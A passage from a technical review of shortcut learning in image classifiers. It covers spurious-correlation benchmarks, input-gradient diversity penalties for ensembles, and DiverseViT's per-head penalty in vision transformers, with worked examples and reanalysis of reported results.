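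Blurring images, altering their colours and turning some grey during training reduced the effect. So did adding a linear layer to an already trained encoder and training that layer so that a classifier could no longer recover the JPEG settings. Both remedies also improved some OOD results. With the augmentations, for example, a ResNet-50 rose from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R, which contains renditions such as paintings and toys, and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. The added layer helped most for the encoders that were initially most sensitive, and sometimes made DINOv2 worse.

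Removing the JPEG traces also made encoders less sensitive to resizing and camera model. Stojnić and colleagues say that this contradicts Li and colleagues' finding that suppressing one shortcut strengthened others. The two results may be compatible. Compression, resizing and camera hardware all leave fine-grained patterns in the pixels, so a network may detect them with the same features, and removing those features would affect all three. A background and a cow beside the car are separate cues, so a network that loses one can still use the other.

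### Are these good benchmarks?

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results for 22 methods and found that the best method often differed between benchmarks. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in different contexts, and scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated across all methods.

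Bell and colleagues propose three conditions for a valid benchmark. Standard training should do clearly worse on some groups than on others. Different methods should get different worst-group scores. And the benchmark should agree most with others that pose a similar problem. For the last condition they measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

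Here $X$ and $Y$ are the images and labels of the worst test group. $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is a model after standard training, and $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the same model trained with more weight on small groups. A large $K$ means discouraging the shortcut makes the correct labels much more probable, while a value near zero means it makes little difference.

Waterbirds met all three conditions. Under standard training, accuracy had a standard deviation of 12.7 points across its groups, and its $K$ was 1.32. ImageNetBG, a test of backgrounds in ImageNet photographs, failed all three, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points and a $K$ of −0.01. NICO++ had a $K$ of −0.47, which suggests that its difficulty comes mostly from something other than a spurious correlation. This would explain much of its disagreement with Waterbirds, because removing a shortcut helps little when the shortcut is not the main problem.

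The endorsement of Waterbirds has limits. Bell and colleagues compared it with, among others, Citybirds, their own copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. The two have the same $K$, and their agreement probably raises both scores on the third condition. $K$ also depends on the model, and Bell and colleagues calculated it for image benchmarks with a ResNet-50. A transformer that already reaches 89.3% accuracy in the worst group after standard training leaves much less for a method to correct, so Waterbirds may be a poorer test for strong pretrained transformers than for the ResNet-50 they used to validate it.

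Benchmark results may also depend on how familiar the images are from pretraining. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* describes Waterbirds, BFFHQ and ImageNet-9 as relatively close to the data used to pretrain current encoders. ImageNet, for example, contains many kinds of bird. A pretrained transformer may do well on Waterbirds because it has already learned to recognise gulls, an advantage that would not carry over to, say, an unfamiliar type of medical scan.

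The images are also artificial. A gull cut out of one photograph and pasted in front of a bamboo forest has the wrong lighting and often the wrong scale, and a digit attached to a truck looks like nothing a camera would record. With both datasets, researchers know in advance which feature is spurious, which is rarely the case in an application. A method can therefore succeed on them by using knowledge that its users would not have.

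But the artificial construction also lets researchers test causes. Ghosal and colleagues could change the background behind a bird and keep everything else the same, and Sagawa and colleagues could balance the test groups only because they made the images themselves. Bell and colleagues used the same control to check their measure, $K$, which rose as they strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and fell as they added noise to the backgrounds. CounterAnimal uses natural photographs, which don't allow this control, so researchers can still disagree about whether its backgrounds cause the errors. The pasted birds and the collages show more clearly than natural photographs whether a transformer uses a particular cue, but good results on them are only weak evidence that a method will work on an unfamiliar shift.

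## Training several models with unaligned input gradients

Shah and colleagues found that averaging ten ordinary networks helps little when all ten rely on the same simple cue. Researchers can encourage networks to rely on different cues by training them together with a diversity penalty, a term in the loss that grows when two models depend on the same features. To measure what a model depends on, *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney et al., 2022) uses the input gradient, the derivative of the model's output score with respect to its input. For an image, the gradient has one number per pixel, which measures how fast the score for "bird" would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The large numbers lie in the sky if the model relies on the blue sky, and along the bird's outline if it relies on the bird's shape.

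### Independence under small changes

*Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification* (Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2018) had already used a very similar penalty, but Teney and colleagues discovered that paper only after writing their own. When several rules fit the training data equally well, an ordinary network may blend them. Ross and colleagues wanted to make models more interpretable by showing an expert each rule separately.

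They call two models $f$ and $g$ locally independent at an input $x$ if tiny random changes to $x$ move the two outputs independently. For a small change $\delta$,

$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) \approx \delta \cdot \nabla f(x), \qquad g(x+\delta) - g(x) \approx \delta \cdot \nabla g(x).$$

If $\delta$ is Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction, the correlation between these two quantities is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. The outputs therefore move independently exactly when the gradients are at right angles. This is why the penalty is the squared cosine, summed over all pairs of models.

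One test used data with eight inputs and four rules. Each rule depended on its own pair of inputs and predicted every training label. A normally trained network learned a mixture of the rules, while four networks trained with the penalty each recovered one of them.

Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, applied the penalty to ensembles. To simulate a distribution shift, they trained on the half of each dataset closest to the centre and tested on the rest. On the Ionosphere dataset, the penalised ensemble reached an AUC of 0.96, against 0.87 for an ensemble whose networks differed only in their starting weights. On Sonar, both scored 0.81. When they predicted deaths in intensive care from 1,000 patient visits, the penalty raised the AUC from 0.684 to 0.711. With more than a million visits it made no difference, and tuning selected the weakest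 penalty tried. Ross and colleagues suggest that more rules fit a small or selectively collected dataset, so a diversity penalty has more alternatives to find.

### One feature extractor, many classifiers

Teney and colleagues split the network in two. A feature extractor $f$, such as a ResNet, turns image $x^k$ into a list of features $h^k = f(x^k)$. Many small classifiers $g_1, \ldots, g_n$, each with two hidden layers, then predict the label from the same features. Their training objective is

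$$\min \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} R(g_i \circ f) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_h g_i^{\star}(h^k) \cdot \nabla_h g_j^{\star}(h^k).$$

The first sum adds up the classification loss $R$ of every classifier. The second adds up the dot products of input gradients over every pair of classifiers and every training image. These are the gradients of $g^{\star}$, a classifier's highest class score. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much diversity matters relative to accuracy. The classifiers start from different random weights because identical ones would receive identical updates and stay identical.

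A dot product multiplies two gradients entry by entry and adds the results, so it is zero if the classifiers respond to entirely different features. The dot product keeps falling as the gradients turn past right angles toward opposite directions, whereas the squared cosine is lowest at right angles. It also depends on the gradients' lengths, so a model can reduce the penalty by becoming less sensitive to everything. Teney and colleagues tried cosines and several more elaborate measures, but none worked better.

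The method compares the models' input gradients because these describe the function each model computes. Comparing weights or internal activations would not work, because two networks can compute the same function with their units in a different order. Training already computes most of what the input gradients require. The extra computation is a second derivative, and Teney and colleagues ran all their experiments on one laptop.

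They first trained the models one after another, penalising each for resembling its predecessors. On images containing a digit, every new model used a different pixel of the digit and never moved to another part of the picture. Training all the models at once solved this problem. Morwani and colleagues got a sequential method to work by identifying the few directions in feature space that the first network used, deleting them from the data and training a second network on what remained. On Waterbirds, when two networks were trained independently, the less accurate one also made 97% of the more accurate one's errors. Morwani's method reduced this overlap to about 85%. Averaging its two networks also made the predictions more robust to random noise in the features, which is a milder test than a change of background.

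### Why the models diverge away from the training data

All the classifiers have to predict the training labels, so any disagreement between them must appear elsewhere. Let $h$ be the features of a new image and $h^{\text{tr}}$ those of a training image close to it. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the classifier as a straight line over the short distance between the two, gives

$$g_i(h) \approx g_i(h^{\text{tr}}) + (h - h^{\text{tr}}) \cdot \nabla_h g_i(h^{\text{tr}}).$$

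The classification loss makes the first term roughly equal for all models. If we subtract the same expression for model $j$, that term cancels:

$$g_i(h) - g_j(h) \approx (h - h^{\text{tr}}) \cdot \left[\nabla_h g_i(h^{\text{tr}}) - \nabla_h g_j(h^{\text{tr}})\right].$$

The disagreement therefore grows with the distance from the training image and with the difference between the gradients. The squared length of that difference is

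$$\|\nabla g_i\|^2 + \|\nabla g_j\|^2 - 2\,\nabla g_i \cdot \nabla g_j ,$$

so for gradients of a given length, a smaller dot product means a larger difference. Suppose the training image shows a bird against the sky and the new one shows the same bird on a lawn. Then $h - h^{\text{tr}}$ consists mostly of the change in background, which lowers the "bird" score of a model that relies on the sky and hardly affects one that relies on shape.

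The approximation only holds near the training data, and a shifted image may be far from it. The two models will also agree on the shifted image if it changed in a direction to which neither is sensitive, even if their gradients otherwise differ. The penalty only makes the models differ, so someone still has to choose one.

### Collages with four cues

Teney and colleagues extended the two-part collages of Shah and colleagues to four parts: a handwritten digit from MNIST, a house-number digit from SVHN, a pullover or coat from Fashion-MNIST, and a car or truck from CIFAR-10. Each part predicts the label perfectly in the 51,200 training collages. In each of the four test sets, only one part predicts the label and the other three are random, so a model's four scores show which part it uses. The classifiers were small fully connected networks that took the shrunken grey images as input, without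 a feature extractor.

The table gives the accuracy of the best model in each collection on each test set. The last row comes from ordinary networks trained on collages in which only the relevant part was predictive.

| Models trained | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 without penalty | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8 with penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
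| 32 with penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 with penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Upper bound | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Without the diversity penalty, all 32 models used the MNIST digit and ignored everything else. Dropout and penalties on the size of the gradients hardly changed this. With the diversity penalty, each of the other parts was learned by some of the models. The best of 96 models covered 87% of the distance between chance and the upper bound on SVHN, 79% on Fashion-MNIST and 63% on CIFAR-10, the hardest cue.

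These figures use oracle selection, which picks the model with the highest accuracy on labelled OOD data. Luck cannot explain much of the accuracy, even though picking the highest of 96 scores favours lucky models. Each test set has 10,240 images, so the best of 96 models guessing at random would score only about 51%.

The models also specialised. In a collection of 32, the model that did best on SVHN scored 79.3% on it and about 50% on the other three test sets. Each model therefore replaced one shortcut with another single cue instead of combining all four.

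### Photographs of activities and pictures in four styles

The Biased Activity Recognition dataset (BAR) contains photographs of six activities. Each activity appears in a typical setting in the training images, such as climbing on rock, and in a different setting in the test images, such as climbing on ice. PACS contains seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Models are trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. Teney and colleagues trained 64 classifiers on frozen features, which came from a ResNet-50 for BAR and a ResNet-18 for PACS.

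These features are averages over the whole image, so the gradients compare feature channels instead of image regions. Teney and colleagues multiplied each gradient by the features before taking the dot product, so a channel that is inactive for an image adds nothing to the penalty. This worked clearly better with a ResNet.

| | BAR, no penalty | BAR, penalty | PACS, no penalty | PACS, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
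| Typical single model | 62.0% | 64.4% | 82.0% | 82.9% |
| Ensemble of all 64 | 63.1% | 66.1% | 82.0% | 82.5% |
| Best single model (oracle) | 64.9% | 67.1% | 82.9% | 84.2% |

The PACS figures are averages over the four test styles. The best model improved on three of them, most on cartoons, and stayed at 96.2% on photographs.

These gains are much smaller than those on the collages and follow a different pattern. On BAR, the typical model improved by 2.4 points and the best by 2.2, so the improvement was spread across the collection. If the penalty had mainly uncovered one robust feature, the best model should have improved more than the rest. Teney and colleagues attribute the higher average to simplicity bias: any push away from the ordinary solution leads to more complex ones, which happen to be better on BAR. They stress that this will not hold for every dataset.

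Another explanation is that the diversity penalty also makes gradients smaller. With a plain penalty on gradient size, the best model reached 67.0% on BAR, almost the same as the 67.1% with the diversity penalty, although the plain penalty's ensemble was less accurate (64.5%). Teney and colleagues chose the strength of every penalty using the BAR test set. This kept the comparison fair, but even the ensemble result, which involves no choice between models, depended on test labels.

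A transfer test provides better evidence. Teney and colleagues took the models that did best on the art paintings in PACS and used them to detect horses and people in VLCS, a separate dataset. The AUC was 79.7% with the diversity penalty, 74.6% without it, and at most 76.3% with any other penalty. The models were selected without using VLCS, so they had learned features that transferred to it, at least for these two classes.

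None of these experiments used a transformer. Those on the collages used small fully connected networks, and those on the other two datasets used small classifiers on convolutional features. Later work tested similar penalties in other settings. *Input-gradient space particle inference for neural network ensembles* (Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues, 2023) uses a Bayesian method to push the gradients of ensemble members apart, and reports better accuracy and calibration than ordinary ensembles on perturbed images. Yunis penalised networks for agreeing on which examples are similar. The resulting ensembles gave substantially better features for image classification than ensembles that differed only in their seeds, but no version of the penalty helped in language modelling.

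### How many models to train

Training more models generally helped on the collages, but Teney and colleagues do not guarantee that any number of models will include a robust one. A single model may rely on both a robust and a spurious feature, such as the bird's shape and the sky, if too few models are trained. If there are too many, the penalty may split one robust feature among several models, so that one responds to the beak, another to the wings, and none recognises birds reliably.

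Data with $D$ input dimensions can support at most $D$ locally independent models, since a $D$-dimensional space can have at most $D$ mutually perpendicular directions. The practical limit is usually lower, because each model also has to predict the labels. On intensive-care data, Ross and colleagues got similar improvements from two strongly separated models and from thirteen weakly separated ones.

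For images, $D$ is the number of pixels, so the limit is very high. This is a problem because most of those directions are unrelated to what the images show.

### Different gradients, same predictions

Suppose two models both rely on the brightness of the sky, $b$, and the images also contain a corner pixel $u$ that is always black, so $u = 0$. Let the models be

$$f = b + u, \qquad g = b - u .$$

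Their gradients with respect to $(b, u)$ are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, which are at right angles, so the squared cosine and the dot product are both zero. But the models give the same output for every image in the dataset, and for every shifted image in which the corner stays black.

Ross and colleagues described this kind of degenerate solution in 2018, after convolutional networks trained on MNIST with their penalty had large gradients at pixels that never change. They also described another, in which the models split the pixels of one object between them, for example by using alternate pixels, so that their gradients do not overlap even though they all depend on the same object. Their remedy was to compress the images with an autoencoder, a network that learns a short description of each image from which it can reconstruct the original, and to apply the penalty to that description.

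Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, found the same behaviour on the four-part collages. With only the independence penalty, many models relied on one or a few pixels each, and it took far more than 32 models before any used a part other than the MNIST digit. A collection of 1,024 models with the cosine penalty reached only 58.1% on SVHN. With the dot product, 128 models reached 84.9%, but eight models averaged 64.2% over the four test sets, compared with 73.7% in the original paper. The later study used smoother images and a smaller network, so the number of models the method needs seems to depend a good deal on such details.

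### Keeping the gradients among natural images

The remedy in *Predicting is not Understanding* rests on the idea that natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel grids. This part is called the data manifold. A model's gradient at an image should point in a direction in which natural images actually vary, so the method adds a second penalty:

$$L_{\text{manifold}} = \left\| \operatorname{proj}(x, \nabla_x f(x)) - \nabla_x f(x) \right\|^2 .$$

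The projection keeps the part of the gradient that lies along the manifold, and the penalty is the squared length of the rest. In the example with the black corner, the projection would turn both $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$, so each model gets a penalty of 1 for its dependence on the corner. Without that dependence, the two models' gradients are identical, and the independence penalty applies in full.

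To estimate the manifold, Teney and colleagues used either principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, or a variational autoencoder, which can also model a curved manifold. Both require unlabelled images, ideally with the kind of variation expected after the shift. For the collages, they used the training and test images together, without labels, which included every combination of the four parts. The method did not require specifying which part was the right one, but it used more information than the original penalty.

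With the second penalty, as few as four models learned all four parts. Accuracy began to fall with more than 24 models, which matches an estimate that the manifold has about 24 dimensions. Before further training, eight models with the autoencoder averaged 76.2% over the four test sets, slightly less than the 79.2% of the 128 models without it. The main gain at this stage was therefore needing fewer models.

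A fine-tuning step raised the average to 84.8%, close to the upper bound of 85.5%. This step turns off both penalties and gives each model its own masked version of the images. Each pixel stays visible only to the model with the largest gradient there, and the other models receive values from random images instead. This lets each model make full use of its own region without going back to relying on the digit. Teney and colleagues did not fine-tune the 128 models in the same way, so the final figures do not directly compare the two penalties.

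They also tested the method on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images to be classified as tumour or normal, with test images from hospitals absent from the training data. They trained 12 linear classifiers on frozen features from a DenseNet, another convolutional network. The best classifier's accuracy on the new hospitals rose from 68.4% to 74.6% with the independence penalty, and to 81.6% when they added the manifold constraint. Fine-tuning and combining the best models raised it to 82.5%. These are again oracle results, and the best classifier on the new hospitals was usually not the one that did best on the validation hospitals. On yes-or-no questions about photographs, the method with three models improved accuracy on rare answers from 66.5% to 72.5%, but this gain disappeared when they included all types of question.

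The Camelyon17 results also depended heavily on the feature extractor. Teney and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten DenseNets that differed only in their random seeds, and the improvement ranged from 0.9 to 15.1 points. The classifiers are trained on frozen features, so no penalty on them can recover a robust feature that the extractor has discarded.

Teney and colleagues point out that training the extractor with the same penalty does not work as a way to obtain new features when the classifiers share it. The extractor could copy one feature, such as the blue of the sky, into several output channels, and each classifier could use a different copy. Their gradients with respect to the channels would then be at right angles, even though every classifier would still depend on the sky's colour.

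## Applying the gradient penalty to the attention heads of one transformer

A vision transformer has many attention heads that process the same input in parallel, so a diversity penalty can act within one network instead of across several. DiverseViT, which Nicolicioiu and colleagues presented at a machine-learning workshop in 2023, trains one transformer on the usual labels and penalises heads that respond to the input in the same way. After training, a user can switch off the heads that follow a spurious cue.

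Training one network takes less compute than training many. Nicolicioiu and colleagues also hoped that the transformer's inductive biases would rule out the degenerate solutions from the previous section, where models satisfied the penalty by relying on isolated pixels. Training needs no OOD images, labelled or unlabelled.

### One gradient per head

Let $x$ be the matrix of tokens that enters an attention layer, with $N$ tokens of length $D$, and let $p^*$ be the model's highest class score. The gradient of $p^*$ with respect to $x$ has one number for every channel of every token, but it mixes the influence of all $H$ heads. Because the layer adds up the heads' outputs $h_i$, the chain rule splits the gradient into one part per head:

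$$\nabla_x = \frac{\partial p^*}{\partial x} = \sum_{i=1}^{H} \nabla_{x_i}, \qquad \nabla_{x_i} = \frac{\partial p^*}{\partial h_i}\,\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x}.$$

Nicolicioiu and colleagues compute $\nabla_{x_i}$ by running the backward pass through head $i$ alone, which takes $H$ passes for the $H$ heads. All heads take the same tokens as input, so their gradients have the same shape and can be compared. These gradients capture only the tokens' influence on the score through the heads. The tokens also affect the score through the skip connection, which adds $x$ to the layer's output, but the penalty does not act on that route.

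Suppose the input is one token with two channels, and two heads add $3x_1 + 4x_2$ and $4x_1 + 3x_2$ to the score. Their gradients are $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$, which add up to $(7,7)$. Two heads with gradients $(7,0)$ and $(0,7)$ would give the same total even though they depend on different channels, so the method needs each head's gradient separately.

### The penalty

For each token $n$ and each pair of heads, the method scales both gradients to length one and takes their dot product. This gives the cosine of the angle between them:

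$$c_{n,i,j} = \frac{\nabla_{x_i,n} \cdot \nabla_{x_j,n}}{\|\nabla_{x_i,n}\|\,\|\nabla_{x_j,n}\|}.$$

The penalty adds up the squared cosines over all pairs of heads and averages them over the tokens. A weight $\lambda$ then sets how much it counts against the ordinary classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Div}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\,\sum_{i \neq j} (c_{n,i,j})^2, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ERM}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Div}}.$$

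In the example, the dot product of $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$ is 24 and both gradients have length 5, so the cosine is $24/25 = 0.96$ and its square is 0.9216. The sum counts each pair in both orders, so the penalty is $2 \times 0.9216 = 1.8432$, close to the maximum of 2 for two heads. If the second head's gradient were $(4,-3)$, the dot product would be $12 - 12 = 0$ and the penalty would also be 0.

The paper describes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Div}}$ as an average over tokens and pairs of heads, but the formula divides only by the number of tokens. The maximum of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Div}}$ is therefore $H(H-1)$, which is 12 for four heads and 132 for twelve, so the same $\lambda$ gives a stronger penalty in a model with more heads.

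The penalty that Teney and colleagues applied to separate models used the plain dot product, which rewards opposite gradients. This would be a serious weakness for heads, because their outputs are added together. Adding $(100,-100)$ to the first of the earlier gradients, $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$, and subtracting it from the second gives $(103,-96)$ and $(-96,103)$. These still add up to $(7,7)$, so the model as a whole responds to small changes exactly as before, but their dot product has fallen from 24 to −19,776. Larger vectors would lower it without limit, so two heads could keep reducing the penalty by cancelling each other. The squared cosine of the new gradients is 0.995, so the squared penalty treats them as almost the same feature. Separate models have less scope for such cancellation because each has to classify the images on its own.

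Squaring also has a statistical justification. If small random noise disturbs the input, the mutual information between two outputs, meaning how much one tells us about the other, is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 - c^2),$$

as Teney and colleagues note in their later work on separate models. For a cosine of 0.96 this is about 1.27 nats, or 1.8 bits, and for −0.96 it is exactly the same. A head that lowers the score whenever another raises it reacts to the same property of the image.

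The penalty pushes two gradients apart with a strength that depends on the angle $\theta$ between them. The derivative of $\cos^2\theta$ is $-\sin 2\theta$, so the push is strongest at 45 degrees and zero when the gradients are exactly parallel. The heads therefore need different random starting weights, as the separate models do.

### Where heads look does not count

The method scales each token's gradient to length one, so the penalty does not reflect how strongly a head depends on that token. In a collage with one token for the digit and one for the vehicle, head A might have gradient $(10,0)$ at the digit token and $(1,0)$ at the vehicle token, while head B has $(1,0)$ and $(10,0)$. Head A then depends mostly on the digit and head B mostly on the vehicle, which is the kind of specialisation the method is meant to produce. But the cosine between the two heads' gradients is 1 at both tokens,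 so the penalty takes its maximum value of 2.

If we instead joined each head's gradients into one long vector before comparing them, the cosine would be $20/101$, or about 0.2, and the penalty would be only 0.08. Comparing token by token gives a larger penalty because it measures whether heads use different information from each token's vector, not whether they use different parts of the image. This may be sensible in deeper layers, where each token already holds information from the whole image, but it is harder to justify in the first layer, where a token describes a single patch.

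The penalty also does not depend on the overall strength of a head. Suppose a collage shows a truck next to a zero, a digit that usually appears with cars. A digit head adds 3 to the score for "car", and a vehicle head adds 1 to the score for "truck". The model predicts "car", even if the two gradients are at right angles and the penalty is zero. Here the transformer has learned the robust feature but still uses the spurious one.

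### Meeting the penalty without new content

Heads can also satisfy the penalty while relying on the same cue. Let $b$ be the blueness of the background, and suppose an earlier layer writes it into two channels of a token, so that $x = (b, b)$. One head reads only the first channel and the other only the second, so neither uses any information about the bird. Their gradients, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, are orthogonal, so the penalty is zero. But the score contains $b$ twice, so its derivative with respect to $b$ is 2.

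Teney and colleagues warned about this failure for classifiers that share a trainable feature extractor, and the layers below an attention step are such an extractor. These layers can copy one image feature into several perpendicular directions, so the heads can have perpendicular gradients while using the same feature. A token with 64 channels has 64 mutually perpendicular directions, and four heads need only four of them. Randomly oriented gradients with 64 components have an expected squared cosine of $1/64$, so the total over the twelve ordered pairs of four heads would be about 0.19 out of a possible 12. A low penalty is therefore weak evidence that the heads use different features of the image.

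The classification loss does not particularly encourage such copies, but it does not prevent them either. Nicolicioiu and colleagues do not prove that a transformer avoids this solution, so the relevant evidence is how the trained heads behave when the digit and the vehicle indicate different classes.

### Keeping a single head

To remove a head, Nicolicioiu and colleagues multiply its output by zero before the output projection. The rest of the network would then receive a smaller signal than it did in training, so they scale up the remaining heads to compensate. If $K$ is the set of heads they keep, a natural form of this step is

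$$y = \frac{H}{|K|}\sum_{i \in K} h_i W_o^i .$$

The paper does not give the exact factor, but this one follows the usual practice in dropout, which randomly switches units off during training. If four heads each add about 1 to some channel, keeping only one leaves about 1, and multiplying by 4 restores the original total. The weights do not change, and the model needs no further training.

In the experiments, Nicolicioiu and colleagues keep only one head, which they choose by oracle selection on a labelled OOD validation set.

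The paper describes both the penalty and the removal of heads for a single attention layer and does not explain how they extend to several layers. This affects what a "single head" means in a deep transformer, where the MLPs and skip connections remain active. If other heads in earlier layers also remain active, their output contributes to the chosen head's input, so the accuracy measured for that head would partly depend on them.

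### Results on collages and birds

Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared standard training with the penalty, each with all heads active and with only the best one.

| Model | MNIST-CIFAR, in distribution | MNIST-CIFAR, OOD | Waterbirds, in distribution | Waterbirds, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, all heads | 88.80 ± 0.12% | 56.87 ± 4.30% | 96.55 ± 0.22% | 83.37 ± 0.44% |
| Penalty, all heads | 88.40 ± 0.10% | 62.26 ± 1.80% | 96.99 ± 0.11% | 83.87 ± 0.79% |
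| Standard, best head | 90.33 ± 0.19% | 64.40 ± 2.80% | 96.50 ± 0.58% | 85.70 ± 1.64% |
| Penalty, best head | 89.86 ± 1.10% | 70.08 ± 3.15% | 96.99 ± 0.12% | 87.96 ± 0.14% |

On Waterbirds, the penalty alone raised OOD accuracy by half a point, which is within the reported spread, so there is no clear evidence that it helps there without head selection. Selecting the best head of a normally trained model and removing the others raised OOD accuracy by 2.3 points. Doing the same with a penalised model brought the total gain to 4.6 points. In-distribution accuracy hardly changed, so the removed heads were not needed for ordinary images.

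On MNIST-CIFAR, the penalty alone added 5.4 points and head selection alone added 7.5. Nicolicioiu and colleagues suggest that the gain from the penalty alone may be an ensemble effect, in which the heads together capture more varied features.

The paper also concludes that the penalty sharpens the distinction between robust and spurious heads, which makes removing the spurious ones more effective. The Waterbirds figures support this, since selection added 4.1 points to the penalised model and 2.3 to the standard one. On MNIST-CIFAR, however, selection added 7.8 points with the penalty and 7.5 without it, so there is no sign that the penalty made selection more effective there.

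Nicolicioiu, Nicolicioiu and colleagues report somewhat different results in the notes to their released code, *DiverseViT* (2023), averaged over ten training runs per method. The images are 64 by 32 pixels, the shape of an MNIST-CIFAR collage, and the best-head results are close to those in the paper, at 64.5% for standard training and 70.4% with the penalty. With all heads active, though, standard training reached 62.7% and the penalty 64.6%. The penalty's gain without selection is therefore 1.9 points instead of the paper's 5.4, mainly because the baseline is much better than in the paper. If the reported spreads of 1.0 and 1.7 points are standard deviations across the ten runs, the gain is about three standard errors, so it is probably real but small. Choosing the best head added 5.8 points with the penalty and 1.8 without it, so the penalty did make selection more useful in these runs.

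According to the same notes, the model has six layers with four heads each and tokens of length 64, which makes it far smaller than ViT-Base. Standard training uses a learning rate of 0.0001, while the penalised model uses 0.001 and a penalty weight of 100. Comparing each method at its own best settings is fair, but it means the two models differ in more than the penalty. The penalty weight is also high. If the code follows the published formula, the penalty of 0.19 for randomly oriented gradients would add about 19 to the loss, whereas guessing between two classes gives a classification loss of only 0.69.

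Training uses no OOD data, but the settings were chosen using OOD validation accuracy, even in the rows without head selection. A user without labelled OOD images would have to choose $\lambda$ some other way, and in-distribution accuracy would help little because it hardly differs between the rows.

The paper gives no worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, so we cannot tell whether the best head improved mostly on waterbirds on land or on easier images. In the comparison by Ghosal and colleagues, models with average accuracies in this range differed by almost 20 points in worst-group accuracy. Their best pretrained transformer also had a much higher average accuracy after standard training alone than DiverseViT's best head. The DiverseViT paper does not state the size or pretraining of its Waterbirds model, and we don't know whether the penalty would still help a strongly pretrained transformer.

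### How often the vehicle wins

The in-distribution and OOD scores together show how the models handle collages in which the digit and the vehicle disagree. Let $m$ be the accuracy on matching collages and $u$ the accuracy on mismatched ones. If 90% of the in-distribution test images match, as in training, and the OOD test set is evenly mixed, then

$$0.9m + 0.1u = \text{accuracy in distribution}, \qquad 0.5m + 0.5u = \text{OOD accuracy}.$$

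For standard training this gives $m = 96.8\%$ and $u = 17.0\%$. These values assume the even test set in the paper's appendix. If the correlation is reversed, as in the main text, only 10% of the OOD images match, so the left side of the second equation becomes $0.1m + 0.9u$ and the same scores imply a much better model.

| Model | Accuracy on mismatched collages if the OOD test is even | If it is reversed |
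|---|---|---|
| Standard, all heads | 17% | 53% |
| Penalty, all heads | 30% | 59% |
| Standard, best head | 32% | 61% |
| Penalty, best head | 45% | 68% |

The models are in the same order in both columns, so the ambiguity does not affect the claim that the penalty and head selection help, but it does affect how well they appear to work. If the test set is even, the best head of the penalised model still classifies by the digit in more than half of the conflicts. If it is reversed, the ordinary transformer already classifies by the vehicle in slightly more than half.

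All four models are also weaker than they could be. With all heads active, both transformers scored below 89% in distribution, whereas a model that used only the digit would score 90% and one that recognised vehicles perfectly would score 100%. A small transformer trained on these collages apparently learns to recognise the vehicles poorly, which limits how much any diversity method can help.

### Which cue each head follows

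To see whether the heads had specialised, Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested them one at a time on a balanced set of collages, in which the digit gives no information about the vehicle. They measured how well each head's predictions matched the vehicle and how well they matched the digit.

After standard training, heads that predicted the vehicle well tended to predict the digit poorly, and vice versa, but most heads showed no clear difference. With the penalty, most heads predicted only the vehicle or only the digit. This is the paper's best evidence that the heads did more than spread one cue over several channels, since none would have predicted the vehicle if they had all relied on the digit.

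Part of this pattern is a matter of arithmetic. On a mismatched collage, a prediction must agree with exactly one of the two cues, because there are only two classes. The two agreement rates on a balanced set therefore add up to

$$m + 50\%,$$

which is never more than 150%. A head that classifies every matching collage correctly can agree with the vehicle 100% of the time and with the digit 50%, or with each of them 75% of the time, but it cannot do well on both. Some trade-off between the two would appear in any collection of reasonably accurate heads. The informative finding is that the penalty moved most heads away from the middle of this range.

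The test also measures only which feature a head's prediction follows. A head might encode both the digit and the vehicle completely and still predict according to the digit whenever the two conflict. Training a small classifier to identify the vehicle from the head's output would check this. The paper reports no such test, so its description of the heads as overlapping little applies only to their predictions. It also gives the per-head analysis only for MNIST-CIFAR, so we do not know whether the heads divide birds and backgrounds in the same way.

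If the ambiguous test set were even, the scores of the penalised model's best head would imply that the head agrees with the vehicle on 70% of balanced collages and with the digit on 75%, so it would not have specialised in the vehicle. If the set were reversed, the rates would be 80% and 62%, which fits the reported specialisation better. The appendix, which describes the set as even, may therefore be the less accurate of the two descriptions, but these scores are averages over several runs and do not settle the question.

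### Open questions and later tests

Nicolicioiu and colleagues call their experiments early and recommend tests on larger, real-world image datasets, and on language and reinforcement learning. An earlier poster by Nicolicioiu, Nicolicioiu and Alexe, *Diversifying Vision Transformers for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, included two other shortcut tasks. In one, the model has to tell odd digits from even ones while the background colour correlates with the answer. In the other, it learns to balance a pole on a cart while a green dot on the screen indicates the best move. The poster's results on these tasks come from ordinary training, so they show the shortcut problem but do not test the penalty.

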